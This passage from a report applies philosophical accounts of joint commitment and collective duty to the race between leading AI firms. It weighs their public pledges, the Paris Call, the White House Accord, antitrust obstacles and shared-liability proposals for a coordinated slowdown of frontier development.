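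It would be harder to find evidence that a firm lacks the capacity. Blomberg and Petersson don't require anyone to use it, so a firm could race for years and still have it. The experiment in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* can't settle the matter either. Players responded to their opponents' last moves, and raising the maximum risk of a setback from 60% to 90% made no significant difference to how often they chose unsafe development. This suggests that people in a race focus more on their rivals than on the danger. But every pair played under the same competitive rules, so the results don't show what players would have done if something had prompted them to see the danger as a shared problem.

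### From two neighbours to an industry

Blomberg and Petersson are "somewhat sceptical" that accounts of small cases carry over to large ones, such as a country's citizens overthrowing a dictator. In the small case, Agnetha and Benny know exactly who has to act. Each knows that the rescue needs them both, that they can make a great difference together, and what to do after choosing a room. They have no other emergency to attend to. People in large groups often know none of these things, and a demand addressed to all of them may not prompt anyone to think as "we".

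The leading AI firms are closer to the small case, since they know one another and can talk. Past experiments have used face-to-face discussion and a common fate to make people identify with a group, and the firms have both to some degree. But they don't agree on how large the danger is, and "slow down" is much vaguer than "go to room two". The firms would have to settle what it means by talking, since team reasoning in private wouldn't tell them which plan the others had in mind.

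The number of firms also matters. If a hundred firms all had to slow down in the invented stag hunt, each would need to be more than 99.6% confident in every other. If only most of them needed to slow down, a firm could reason that its own choice would probably not affect whether the slowdown succeeded. Schwenkenbecher discusses this problem using an accident in Perth in 2014, when dozens of commuters tilted a train to free a man trapped against the platform. Each could have thought that their own push would make no difference. She argues that someone who starts from what the crowd can do will see a reason to push anyway. That is plausible on a platform, where everyone can see the man and the train. A small developer several months behind the frontier has a much less obvious part to play, and may reasonably doubt that it belongs to the "we".

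## Whether the firms' public promises amount to a joint commitment

Rivals are a plural subject only if each has openly expressed readiness to act with the others, so rivals who have said nothing to one another do not qualify. Since 2023, however, the AI firms have founded an industry body, published safety policies and signed declarations with governments, and in September 2026 the leaders of the four biggest labs all called for a slower pace. If these statements amount to a joint commitment, the firms are a group even by Gilbert's standard, and a firm that races ahead breaks an obligation to the others.

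### Four kinds of promise

Suppose two bars stand side by side in a residential street, and the neighbours can't sleep. The bars might come to close at eleven in any of four ways:

- They have parallel policies if each decides for its own reasons to close at eleven.
- They make promises to a third party if each tells the local council that it will close at eleven.
- They make conditional promises if each tells the other, "We'll close at eleven if you do."
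- They have a joint commitment if they agree to keep the street quiet together after eleven.

These arrangements look the same on most nights, but they differ when one bar stays open until one in the morning and the other closes. With parallel policies, the late bar has broken no promise. If it promised the council, the council can demand that it keep the promise, but the bar next door has no more standing to do so than anyone else in the street. If it made a conditional promise to the other bar, it has broken that promise, but only because the other bar closed. Under a joint commitment, the other bar can demand that it close, whether or not either bar has closed yet.

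Gilbert complicates the second case because she thinks a promise is itself a joint commitment between the person who makes it and the person who accepts it. On her view, each bar forms a plural subject with the council, but not with the other bar.

### "We will if they will"

Firms that fear losing ground to their rivals prefer conditional promises, but two firms can both keep such promises without either changing what it does. Suppose two bars each promise to close early if the other does. If both stay open until one in the morning, neither has broken its promise, and they could go on this way for years while the noise keeps the neighbours awake.

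In *Is an Agreement an Exchange of Promises?* (1993), Gilbert argued that no exchange of promises can create the obligations that an ordinary agreement does. When two people make an agreement, both become obligated to act, their obligations begin at the same moment, and each obligation depends on the other. Two unconditional promises lack this dependence, because each person would be bound even if the other had promised nothing. If each promise is conditional on the other person's conduct, neither person is obligated to act. If only one promise is conditional, one person is bound before the other. Gilbert concluded that an agreement is instead a joint commitment.

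An expression of readiness for a joint commitment is conditional only on the other party expressing the same readiness. Once two bar owners have both expressed readiness to commit jointly to closing their bars, both are obliged to close, and neither may wait for the other to close first. If several AI firms have all spoken in favour of slowing down but any of them is still waiting for the others to act, they have not yet jointly committed to slowing down.

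This distinction is unclear in everyday speech. "I'll go for a walk if you will" is usually an invitation. Gilbert could say that the reply "Then I will" completes a joint commitment, while Collins sees only two people making separate decisions. A company that says it would slow down if its rivals did might also be inviting them to agree, but that reading is less natural when the company is explaining to the public why it hasn't slowed down.

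### What the firms have said

| Commitment or proposal | Who spoke | To whom | Condition | Right of exit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum, from July 2023 | Member companies | One another | Membership | A member can leave |
| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | Sixteen companies, later twenty | The host governments and the public | None that depends on rivals | Each company can revise its own policy |
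| *Pacing the Frontier*, July 2026 | Employees | The US government | None, since it is a request | Not mentioned |
| Statements of 12 September 2026 | Leaders of the four biggest labs | The public | None for Anthropic's outside evaluators; limits on pace need coordination | Not mentioned |
| White House Accord, 29 September 2026 | Six companies | The US president | None reported | Voluntary, with no legally binding rules |
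| Paris Call, 9 November 2026 | Governments, companies and civil society groups | One another and the public | Outside evaluation only "where appropriate" | Not mentioned |
| OpenAI's proposal, 30 November 2026 | Altman and Brockman | Every frontier lab | Other labs have to agree on the limits | Left open |
| Anthropic's answer, 4 December 2026 | Jared Kaplan | OpenAI, in effect | Doubts about OpenAI's measure | Nothing to leave yet |

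The Seoul commitments, made at a summit in South Korea, are promises to a third party to adopt parallel policies. The companies promised to publish how they would test their models for severe risks and what they would do about those risks. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by the AI evaluation group METR, compares the twelve policies that companies had published by December 2025. Companies had started writing these policies in September 2023, before the Seoul summit. Nine of the twelve name levels of capability that would call for stronger safeguards. Eight include conditions for halting development, but xAI's does not. All twelve provide for updates, and a company can update its own policy without a rival's consent.

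The companies at Seoul did not make their promises depend on what their rivals did, so a firm could not excuse its own breach by pointing to another firm's. OpenAI weakened the independence of its promise in 2025, when it reserved the right to adjust its safeguards if a competitor released a risky system without comparable safeguards.

In the White House Accord, each firm accepted measures that it applies to itself, but the accord is easier to mistake for a joint commitment because the heads of rival companies signed it together. *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (webindia123, 2026) describes it as joint and morally binding. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the firms voluntarily accepted internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*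 (Basu, 2026) summarizes the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

The list of signatories supports this reading. Two weeks earlier, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg had rejected a coordinated slowdown. *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (Huamani, 2026) reports him saying that every lab has the responsibility and the incentive to move at a safe pace, and can take "its own actions" to do so. Jensen Huang of Nvidia thought each company should pace itself and that market forces were enough. Both companies joined the Accord, which gives each firm responsibility for its own models, so neither man had to change his mind. Their support would be very surprising if the Accord had committed the six firms to slowing down together.

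The government also supervises the Accord. On 3 December the White House announced that the six firms would form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month, as Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). If Meta missed the deadline, the White House could complain that Meta had broken its word. Anthropic could call Meta careless, but it could not make the same complaint.

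### Agreements between companies

The Frontier Model Forum is a better candidate for a joint commitment. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in July 2023 to support safety research and share good practice, and Amazon and Meta joined the following year. In March 2025 the Forum announced that its members had signed an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. The companies made this agreement with each other, and each is supposed to benefit from what the others disclose. If OpenAI found a serious flaw that affected everyone's models and kept quiet, Google could reasonably say that OpenAI owed it a warning.

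Some of the leading firms have probably been a plural subject for the purpose of sharing safety information since well before 2026. But xAI was not a founder, and sharing information about dangers leaves each firm free to develop AI as fast as it likes.

In the Paris Call, hosted by President Macron of France, the signatories describe themselves as a group more openly than anywhere else in the record. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) refers to a "shared interest and common responsibility", and the signatories "commit today to establishing a structured framework for cooperation". Developers, researchers and policymakers undertake to create a common framework for evaluating frontier models. On Gilbert's account, this is close to a textbook expression of readiness, because everybody signed the same words in public on the same day and no signatory could carry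 out the task alone.

The obligations the text places on developers are again ones that each can meet separately. Developers will disclose their models' capabilities and known risks, and make sure they can shut down models under their control, even during training. They will support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". The signatories only recognise the value of better arrangements for warning one another of serious incidents, and of exploring "whether a cooperation mechanism would help".

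Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, reports that the French safety group CeSIA thought the text lacked enforcement. That is a good reason to expect little from it, but a joint commitment doesn't need enforcement. If José and Marta are jointly committed to walking to the bank, José owes it to Marta to keep walking even though nobody will fine him if he stops.

Membership is a bigger problem. Anthropic and OpenAI signed, along with Microsoft, Mistral AI and several smaller companies, but Google and SpaceXAI are not on the list. Any plural subject would also include countries such as Norway and Bahrain. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) names ten companies and says that the call remains open to new endorsements, which works like one of Gilbert's entry rules. A day later, the Dutch government's list had three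 more countries but omitted Sakana AI, leaving nine companies. The omission may be a clerical error. If Sakana AI withdrew, Gilbert's theory implies that the other signatories could ask why it had not sought their agreement.

Even the text varies between versions. The Canadian version includes transparency, incident reporting and risk management among the areas of consensus, and the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) adds verification, which is important for firms that don't trust one another.

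### From July to September

*Pacing the Frontier*, the July statement, asks the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing AI down. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, points out that it does not ask any company to slow down now. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, told her they didn't want a pause.

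The signatories may well be a plural subject, since 1,386 people have now signed a sentence that begins "We request". If one of them told Congress that nobody at the labs wanted such tools, the others could object that this was not what they had all said. But the group is made up of employees, and it exists to make a request.

John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wrote in *Pacing the Frontier* that he signed because the statement "helps establish common knowledge about the possible need for coordination mechanisms". Common knowledge is one of Gilbert's conditions for a joint commitment, so he was helping to make one possible. But Gilbert's condition requires common knowledge that each party is ready to act with the others, and people can know that they may need to coordinate without being ready to do it. Schulman seems to have noticed the difference, because he added that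 he would like the labs to start designing the mechanisms voluntarily.

The companies' positions had differed in June. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Anthropic thought it would be good for the world to have the option to slow down or pause. A day earlier, OpenAI had argued that democratic governments must ultimately set the rules, and that no single lab or company should decide the pace.

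By 12 September the firms' leaders sounded much closer to agreement. That morning Amodei published his plan, whose stated goal was "pacing the frontier", a phrase he linked to the employees' statement. An hour later Elon Musk, who had stayed out of earlier calls for a slowdown, wrote "Dario is right." Altman wrote "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier", and in the evening Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called the direction correct but said that "the details need working through". Berkowitz thought the day might be remembered as the one when "industry moguls vowed to limit themselves".

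"Vowed" is too strong a word for most of these statements. Anthropic did promise that day to let outside evaluators work inside the company, and Altman said that OpenAI would do the same. On the pace of development, Musk and Hassabis agreed with an essay, which left limits on the rate of progress to a later step that would require the firms to coordinate.

### OpenAI's proposal and Anthropic's answer

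The exchange at the end of November looks more like the one between Jack and Sue. Altman and Brockman addressed the other labs directly. They wanted labs to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human abilities, and to require proof of adequate safeguards before anyone passes each limit. They also wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than lose human control over the future. According to Constantin, they called this "a commitment every frontier lab should be willing to make".

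A lab can resolve by itself never to build something it can't control. If every lab did so, they would have parallel policies rather than a joint commitment. Limits on capability, however, require an agreement among labs. OpenAI suggested measuring capability by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text, but it didn't propose a first limit, so labs had nothing specific to accept.

Four days later Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Anthropic, 2026). He published Anthropic's own perplexity figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that the measure misses much of what makes models capable, that labs could easily game it, and that it would push them towards more reinforcement learning. His reply is like Sue answering Jack's request to join her by saying that she would like company but is not sure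 about his route.

Sue and Jack would still be on a walk together, because they can agree to walk before they agree where to go. Whether the same is true of the two companies depends on what Kaplan accepted. He was clearly willing to work with OpenAI on measurement, but he did not say that Anthropic would stop at a limit if OpenAI did. OpenAI had not yet named a limit.

### Who can speak for a firm

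So far, this report has treated an executive's words as the company's. On Gilbert's account, they are the company's only when the executive speaks within the authority that the company's members have granted.

Employees usually have no authority to commit their firm. The comments published with *Pacing the Frontier* carry a notice that they were made in a personal capacity. This mostly holds for senior employees too. Shengjia Zhao, Meta's chief scientist, signed the statement in July and commented that society "might not be ready for" the pace of AI progress. When Zuckerberg distanced Meta from the slowdown in September, he did not break a commitment by Meta, because Zhao had not made one on its behalf. Amodei's signature is harder to classify, since he signed as one employee among many but is also the person most able to commit Anthropic.

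A chief executive is in a stronger position to commit a firm, but not everyone who spoke for the four labs is one. Hassabis is the chairman and co-founder of Google DeepMind and the chief scientist of its parent company, Alphabet. When the firms met President Trump on 29 September, Sundar Pichai represented Google and Brockman represented OpenAI, according to TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact*. Hassabis's post on 12 September is therefore good evidence of what the lab's leaders thought, but weak evidence that Alphabet was ready to give up any of its lead.

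It also matters whether an executive is speaking for the company. Altman's post about pacing the frontier could have been a personal opinion. Days earlier, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, had published a long text in the company's name. Huamani quotes him as writing that "we will advocate" for international approaches to deciding when development should slow or stop, even if this slowed OpenAI's own progress. His "we" plainly means OpenAI. But he promised to argue for such approaches, which OpenAI can do while training models at full speed.

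Boards formally have the final say over most large decisions. Directors usually leave ordinary business to the chief executive, and that probably includes agreeing to an outside audit. It does not include agreeing to a slowdown that might lose the company its lead. If a chief executive promised such a slowdown without the board's support, Gilbert could say that the company was never committed, because the executive had exceeded the authority the members had given. That answer is unlikely to satisfy rivals who relied on the promise.

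OpenAI's board can have the legal power to decide for the company without most of its members accepting the decision as the company's. This happened in November 2023, when the board dismissed Altman. Almost all the staff threatened to leave, and he was back within five days with a largely new board. A rival that wants to know whether OpenAI has committed to slowing down would therefore be wise to check that the chief executive, the board and at least the senior researchers agree.

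### Whether they have already committed

The argument that the four firms have jointly committed to slowing down starts with how little Gilbert requires. In her example, Jack and Sue commit to walking together with one question and one answer, without discussing speed, route or when to turn back. On 12 September, Amodei proposed that frontier firms coordinate on the pace of progress, and the leaders of three rivals endorsed the proposal within hours. The statements were public, so each leader knew what the others had said and knew that the others knew it too. The leaders had the authority, or something close to it, to set their companies' direction. Altman also used the first person plural, writing "we need to".

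The firms' later conduct also fits this account. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models later that month, accepting a competitive disadvantage. Anthropic brought in outside evaluators and delayed its next model. By December the two companies were publishing comparable figures and discussing how to measure what they wanted to limit. Since Gilbert allows joint commitments to form gradually, a defender could say that these firms have been forming one since the summer and have only the details left to settle.

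The lack of exit terms would not defeat this argument. Everyone involved surely assumes that a company may withdraw from a voluntary arrangement. If they assume this openly, it is the kind of special understanding that Gilbert allows. Even without that understanding, Gomez-Lavin and Rachar's more relaxed rule would let a firm leave by giving notice, unless it had promised to stay.

But the argument depends on treating agreement about what should happen as readiness to do it. Four colleagues who all say the office ought to have a Christmas party have not arranged one, and none of them can complain later that the others failed to turn up. "Dario is right" is a remark of this kind, and so is Altman's "we need to pace the frontier", at least on its most natural reading.

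The four leaders also seem to have meant different things by "pacing". Altman said that progress would remain rapid but "should be slower than it otherwise could be", because monitoring and safety cases (documented arguments that a system is safe) have significant costs. A slowdown like that could result from each firm taking its own precautions. Amodei's second step, by contrast, would set common limits on the rate of progress. Musk had suggested over the summer that the labs' leaders meet and that competitors test one another's models for a week or two before release. Hassabis had proposed an industry-funded standards body modelled on the one that oversees American stockbrokers. These ideas are compatible, and each would need the others' cooperation, but the leaders have each proposed a different one and have not yet agreed to carry out any of them.

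Amodei's second essay, from November, is the best evidence that no joint commitment to slow down existed by then. If he had thought that the other three firms owed Anthropic a slower pace, this essay was the place to remind them. Instead, he proposed legislation and described what Anthropic had done as "voluntary and unilateral". He expected to influence rivals through competition for staff and reputation, which he calls a race to the top, and he compared the effect to Adam Smith's invisible hand. Searle's business graduates have almost exactly the same attitude, and they are not acting together.

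A joint commitment can exist even if one party wants to get out of it, but it has to be common knowledge among the parties. The man who made the original proposal described his company as acting alone two months later, which makes it hard to argue that all four firms openly understood themselves to be bound.

The four leaders may have made a weaker joint commitment. Gilbert thinks people can jointly commit to believing something as a body, and the leaders might have done this with the belief that the frontier needs pacing. If Musk said next week that the worry was nonsense, Hassabis could answer, "But we all agreed about this." That might be an appeal to a joint commitment, but it could also mean only that Musk had changed his mind without explanation. Altman said "I agree", which may express only his own belief, and on Gilbert's view four people can each believe something without believing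 it as a group.

How close the firms have come to a joint commitment depends on what the commitment is for. The members of the Frontier Model Forum, which include three of the four biggest labs if Google counts in place of its subsidiary, are plausibly jointly committed to sharing certain information about dangers. Anthropic and OpenAI are plausibly committed, together with several governments and smaller companies, to building a common framework for evaluating models. Neither group has committed to slowing frontier development. SpaceXAI's owner has signed the Accord and praised Amodei's essay, but neither act gave SpaceXAI a role in any joint action with its rivals.

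The four firms have not yet jointly committed to slowing the frontier. They are in the same position as Jack and Sue when each wanted the other's company and had begun to say so. OpenAI and Anthropic have gone a little further than the other two. If OpenAI accepts Kaplan's offer, the two firms will be jointly committed to finding a measure they can both accept, and each will owe the other an honest attempt to find one, but neither will yet have an obligation to the other to slow down.

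## What a collective duty would ask of each firm

Suppose the leading firms ought to slow frontier AI development together but aren't doing so. Each firm's directors still have to decide how their own company should behave in the meantime. Philosophers, including some who deny that the firms have a duty as a group, have given several answers.

### Promoting, mimicking and helping directly

Cripps imagines a crowd of holidaymakers who see a child drowning. Most of them would have to act together to save the child, and nobody has organised a rescue. She considers three duties each of them might have. A promotional duty is to get the joint rescue started. A mimicking duty is to do what a fair plan would have assigned you, if there had been one. A direct duty is to protect the people at risk yourself, or with a few others who are willing.

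An AI firm would carry out a promotional duty by negotiating with its rivals and pressing governments for common rules. It would carry out a mimicking duty by keeping to the pace that a fair agreement would set, even if no other firm did. Its direct duties might include helping hospitals repair software that its models could attack, or checking a rival's models for dangerous behaviour. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) describes how Anthropic and OpenAI each ran their own safety tests on the other's public models in 2025.

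Cripps puts promotional duties first because she thinks they are the most efficient, fair and effective, and she adds direct duties as a supplement. She is more doubtful about mimicking, which in the climate case means living a "green" life, and thinks it is worthwhile mainly as a way of carrying out one of the other two duties. For example, Anthropic's 14-day wait before using a new model to build the next one does little to slow the frontier while other firms don't wait, but it might help persuade them that a longer wait is workable.

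### Letting go of the strap

Placani thinks this order is wrong for people who are causing the harm. Cripps compares climate change to a burst dam above a crowded area, where bystanders could each pull a few people from the water but would do better to repair the dam together. Placani replies that emitters are more like people tearing pieces off the dam than like bystanders, and that the first thing such people should do is stop.

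Placani's own example is a subway car in which ten strangers each hold a strap. Without their knowledge, a mechanism connects the straps to a rope around an innocent person's neck. Each passenger adds too little weight to notice, but together they are strangling the victim. Placani thinks that once they see their reflection in the window and realise what is happening, each of them should let go, even if there were a billion passengers. They may also have a duty to organise the others, but it doesn't replace the duty to let go.

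For an AI firm, letting go means leaving the race. The firm could stay open and keep selling its existing models, as OpenAI did during its September pause. Placani exempts emissions that people need to live, and perhaps to live decently, but no company needs a more capable model in that sense. She also accepts that people could meet the duty by offsetting their emissions if offsets worked, but she doubts that they do. A firm that says its safety research makes up for its speed is claiming something like an offset, so it would have to show that the research removes at least as much danger as the speed adds.

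### Joining forces

Collins also discusses a beach rescue in which the only way to reach a drowning swimmer is to form a human chain. On her view, the beachgoers have no duty as a group until they have some way of deciding together, but each has an individual duty to help create one. *So What's My Part?* (Schulz 2023) quotes her as saying that each should "act responsively to the other members with a view to remedying the situation". Once the collective exists, its members must use their influence to get it to assign roles that would together achieve the rescue, and then carry out their own.

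Frank Hindriks defends a similar duty to join forces. Someone who can't prevent a harm alone should approach others, persuade them to contribute and then act with them. Lawford-Smith (2015), in *What 'We'?*, adds that we should build such groups before we need them. Starting one seems fairly easy on her account, since one party can draw up the goals and the procedure for assigning roles, and only two parties need to accept them. So two AI firms could set up a body to decide the pace of their work and let others join later.

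Aas (2015), in *Distributing Collective Obligation*, objects that Collins can't explain what goes wrong when all the beachgoers are lazy and the swimmer drowns, although saving her would have been easy. Collins would say that each of them wrongly failed to try to form a collective. But since the others were lazy, nobody could have expected to achieve anything by trying, so it is hard to see why anybody had to try. Aas says instead that the group had a duty to save the swimmer, and that its members failed because they weren't even willing to help if others would.

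Aas works out what members owe by imagining the bodyguards of the Roman emperor Caligula. Only the guards can remove him, and no guard can do it alone. They are under surveillance, so they can't plan anything, and a failed attempt would have horrible consequences for whoever made it. Each guard thinks his colleagues are decent men who might join in, but can't be sure. Aas concludes that the guards together ought to kill Caligula, but that no guard has to strike first.

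Now suppose that some of the guards would lose their nerve if an attempt began. All the guards are equally unsure of one another, but Aas excuses only those who were ready to act. So a member with reasonable doubts about the others is excused only if it is also prepared to do its part as soon as it becomes sufficiently confident that they will do theirs.

Being ready is demanding because it includes taking the steps that make readiness effective. A customer who is willing to pay at a cash-only restaurant must be willing to pay in cash. AI firms can talk to one another more freely than the guards could, so a firm that is ready to slow down should say so, ask whether its rivals are ready and help remove whatever is stopping them. It should also have a board-approved plan for slowing down. A firm that has promised investors a more capable model every three months isn't ready, even if its chief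 executive calls for coordination.

### "A rival would build it anyway"

A firm can answer any of these demands by saying that if it did not build a dangerous system, a rival would. The strength of this excuse depends on what the firm was supposed to do.

| Account | What the firm must do | If a rival really would build the system |
|---|---|---|
| Cripps: promotional duty | Work for an agreement or a law | No excuse, since this is why the firms need an agreement |
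| Cripps: direct duty | Protect people, alone or with willing partners | No excuse, since people need protection whoever builds it |
| Mimicking duty | Keep to a fair pace alone | A good excuse, unless the example would influence others |
| Collins and Hindriks | Approach rivals and help to form a group | An excuse only if approaching them would be hopeless |
| Placani | Stop contributing | No excuse, but leaving might make things worse |
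| Aas | Be ready to slow down, and make this known | An excuse only for a firm that is ready |

The claim that a rival would have done it anyway also leaves out timing. If the rival would have needed another eight months, the firm has brought the danger forward by eight months. Amodei thinks even a year or two of extra safety research could make a great difference. In Gan's model, a single lab that slows down reduces the chance of catastrophe noticeably, even if its rivals carry on.

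The excuse is most suspicious when several firms offer it about one another. Each of four firms may truthfully say that the other three would go ahead, but this is true only because all four have the same attitude. Aas discusses the philosopher Robert Goodin's worry that badly motivated people could excuse one another in this way. He imagines a towing company whose staff care so little about their work that nobody checks whether the others would do their part. It would be ridiculous to conclude that none of them ought to do anything. The excuse is less suspicious when a firm offers it about a developer that has refused serious proposals to slow down.

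Placani's account is the hardest to reconcile with the excuse that someone else would step in. We can add to her example a queue of people waiting to take any free strap. If the next person weighs the same, letting go won't help the victim, but a passenger still shouldn't keep helping with the strangling. Likewise, a hired killer can't defend himself by saying somebody else would have taken the job.

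If the next person in the queue is much heavier, a passenger who holds on does the victim some good by keeping that person out. A careful AI firm might do the same by staying in the race. But every firm thinks it is the careful one, so a firm that relies on this argument should want outsiders to check whether it is more careful than the firm that would replace it. While it stays in the race, it should also try to get all the firms to stop together. Even the best version of the excuse therefore leaves Cripps's promotional duty fully in force.

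### Fair shares

Even a firm that wants to do its part may not know what its part is. Schulz argues that a collective duty almost never settles this. He imagines a three-member student climate society that ought to organise a protest. The members have to get permission from the authorities, run a social media campaign and paint a banner, but the duty to hold the protest doesn't determine who does which task. They need a rule for dividing the work, which he calls a distributive scheme, and a moral argument for choosing one rule over another.

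The rule for dividing a collective duty among AI firms could decide which firm leads the industry. In an invented case, three firms together use 180 units of computing power a year to train frontier models, and they ought to cut this total to 120.

| Rule | Firm A (100 now) | Firm B (60 now) | Firm C (20 now) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each cuts the same amount | 80 | 40 | 0 |
| Each cuts the same percentage | 67 | 40 | 13 |
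| All accept the same ceiling | 50 | 50 | 20 |

The first rule puts Firm C out of the business, the second preserves Firm A's lead, and the third removes that lead. All three achieve the same total, so a firm that rejects one of them isn't necessarily shirking. But it can't reasonably reject all three and then cite the lack of an agreed rule as its reason for not cutting anything.

A collective duty might also require a firm to do more when the others do less. Schulz quotes Schwenkenbecher, who says that you may perhaps give less towards a colleague's farewell present if other people aren't paying their fair share, but that it seems less acceptable to refuse help only because your share is unfair when somebody's life is at stake. Schulz agrees, but warns against treating emergencies as the normal case, because people do argue about who should do what in response to climate change and many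 other problems. An AI catastrophe would threaten lives, so unfairness alone is a weak reason for a firm to refuse extra work.

A better reason is that the extra work may not help. Suppose the firms agree to cut by equal percentages, but Firm B refuses and stays at 60. The others can still reach the total if they each cut by half, to 50 and 10. But Firm B, the one firm that refused to slow down, would then be training the largest models, so the others' extra restraint would be a poor substitute for its own. Safety research is different, because if Firm B does none, Firm A can do Firm B's share and the public gets much the same benefit. So a firm may well have to do more than its fair share of research and protection when others do less, but it doesn't follow that it must slow down twice as much.

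### Antitrust law

A firm that tries to agree on a slower pace with its rivals may be sued. On 18 September 2026, six days after the leaders of the four biggest labs endorsed a slowdown, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued the companies. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that they object to an agreement to slow down, which they say gives subscribers less for their money, but not to any company slowing down by itself. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the complaint relies on the companies' public statements.

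The Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, prohibits agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts normally treat an agreement between competitors to restrict output as illegal whatever its purpose. They judge most other agreements by the "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition against the benefits. Felstead applies these rules to several ways of pausing AI development. A firm that pauses without any understanding with its rivals runs little risk, but firms that promise each other by contract to pause run a considerable risk. If a law requires the pause, firms that obey it don't violate antitrust law.

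Felstead thinks most other cooperation on safety, such as testing each other's models or sharing incident reports, would probably survive a legal challenge. But private parties as well as the government can sue, and the uncertainty alone may deter firms.

Antitrust law therefore discourages the clearest kind of commitment, a joint one to slow down. A joint commitment would let each firm hold the others to it. But it would also give plaintiffs their best evidence of an agreement between the firms, so a cautious company lawyer will prefer that each firm adopt a similar policy separately.

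Felstead surveys several remedies. Congress could amend the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, under which courts already apply the rule of reason to joint research. The act doesn't cover agreements to restrict output, so he suggests an exception for pauses that respond to a specific danger, end after a fixed time and are open to review. A separate exemption could protect firms that exchange information about serious risks, as a 2015 law does for cybersecurity. The antitrust agencies withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024. They could issue new ones or tell a firm in advance how they would respond to a particular plan, though neither step would prevent private lawsuits.

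The companies asked for much more. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that they approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse. In November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked its contributors whether such a slowdown needs special protection or whether existing law can already identify genuine safety cooperation. An American exemption wouldn't settle the matter abroad. Constantin (2026), in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*, notes that there is nobody in Europe whom the companies could ask for a waiver.

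Each firm still has a duty to try. Aas discusses whether the German army could have overthrown Hitler, given that its officers didn't dare tell one another what they thought. If part of the obstacle was an old code of honour that forbade them to deceive the secret police, and they were able to give it up, he thinks they should have. Likewise, a firm whose lawyers forbid it to discuss a slowdown should ask for permission, and it can lobby for a legal limit without agreeing anything with its rivals. But it needs permission only for what a slowdown requires, and the broader the exemption it asks for, the harder it is to believe that safety is the reason.

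### Rules that protect the leaders

The administration's worry about "moat-digging" is reasonable. The firms best placed to write joint rules are already ahead, and they have the most to gain from a speed limit. Expensive audits would also burden a small company more than Google.

Some terms would be suspicious in any safety agreement. Felstead gives the example of two labs that agree not to sell their safest models below a certain price, perhaps to pay for more safety research. In another example, one lab sells only to businesses and the other only to consumers. Neither arrangement would slow the frontier, so the firms couldn't justify it by their duty to slow it.

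Other terms are harder to judge because a rule can protect both the public and the leading firms. Rules based on Cripps's idea of a safe level of contribution would apply only to firms whose work adds more than a certain amount of danger, so a small developer could grow without restriction until it reached that level. The leaders could also let someone else choose between the rules in the table above, since each can easily predict which one it would gain from.

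### Sharing the bill

A legislature could make the firms financially responsible for one another without waiting for them to agree on anything. Friedman's *Turning Rivals into Watchdogs* proposes "shared residual liability". If one frontier firm caused a catastrophe and couldn't pay for all the damage, the other frontier firms would have to cover the rest. Riskier firms would owe larger shares, much as riskier banks pay more to the US agency that insures bank deposits. A formula could estimate each firm's risk from such things as its computing power and AI revenue.

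At present, a firm has no financial reason to guard against losses greater than it could pay. Friedman mentions an estimate that Covid-19 cost the United States $16 trillion, and an AI system might help someone spread a worse disease. Under his scheme, the industry would bear more of the cost of such a disaster, so each firm would want to know how careful its rivals were. Firms might insure one another, as many large American law firms do even though they compete for clients.

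Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, favours a similar arrangement, in which a specialised insurer, ideally owned jointly by the developers, covers a few major developers against catastrophes. Trout, who works for an AI insurance company, admits that insurance can make people careless because somebody else will pay. He thinks it reduces harm only when the insurer's efforts to prevent losses outweigh this effect. He also thinks the right kind of insurer probably wouldn't emerge unless the law required firms to buy cover, and he would stop a firm from meeting that requirement through an insurer that it alone owned.

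Friedman's proposal would create some of the dependence that Cripps requires. If firms had to pay for one another's disasters, each could stay solvent only if the others were careful, whether or not it cared about safety or saw them as partners. A firm could therefore no longer leave the group by changing its mission statement.

The scheme has limits, since even the whole industry might be unable to pay for the worst disasters. It would also give established firms a financial reason to oppose a reckless newcomer, which is useful, but they could do harm by falsely calling a careful newcomer reckless. And a company that had to pay for a rival's disaster would not necessarily be to blame for it, any more than Jubb's dog owner is to blame for the ruined washing.

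### Designing a commitment

Anyone drafting an agreement between the firms must first decide what should trigger it. If each firm promises only to slow down if the others do, they can all keep their promises while continuing to race. Each firm could instead sign a text that takes effect when a stated number of firms have signed. As with Gilbert's joint commitments, no firm would have to commit first, and each would need to trust the others much less than it would in a stag hunt. The number should be high enough for the slowdown to work but low enough that one firm can't block it by refusing to sign.

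The trigger must also be precise. OpenAI once promised to stop competing with a careful project that was close to success, but it offered only "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as a typical condition. Felstead complains that the promise defined neither "close" nor which projects would qualify.

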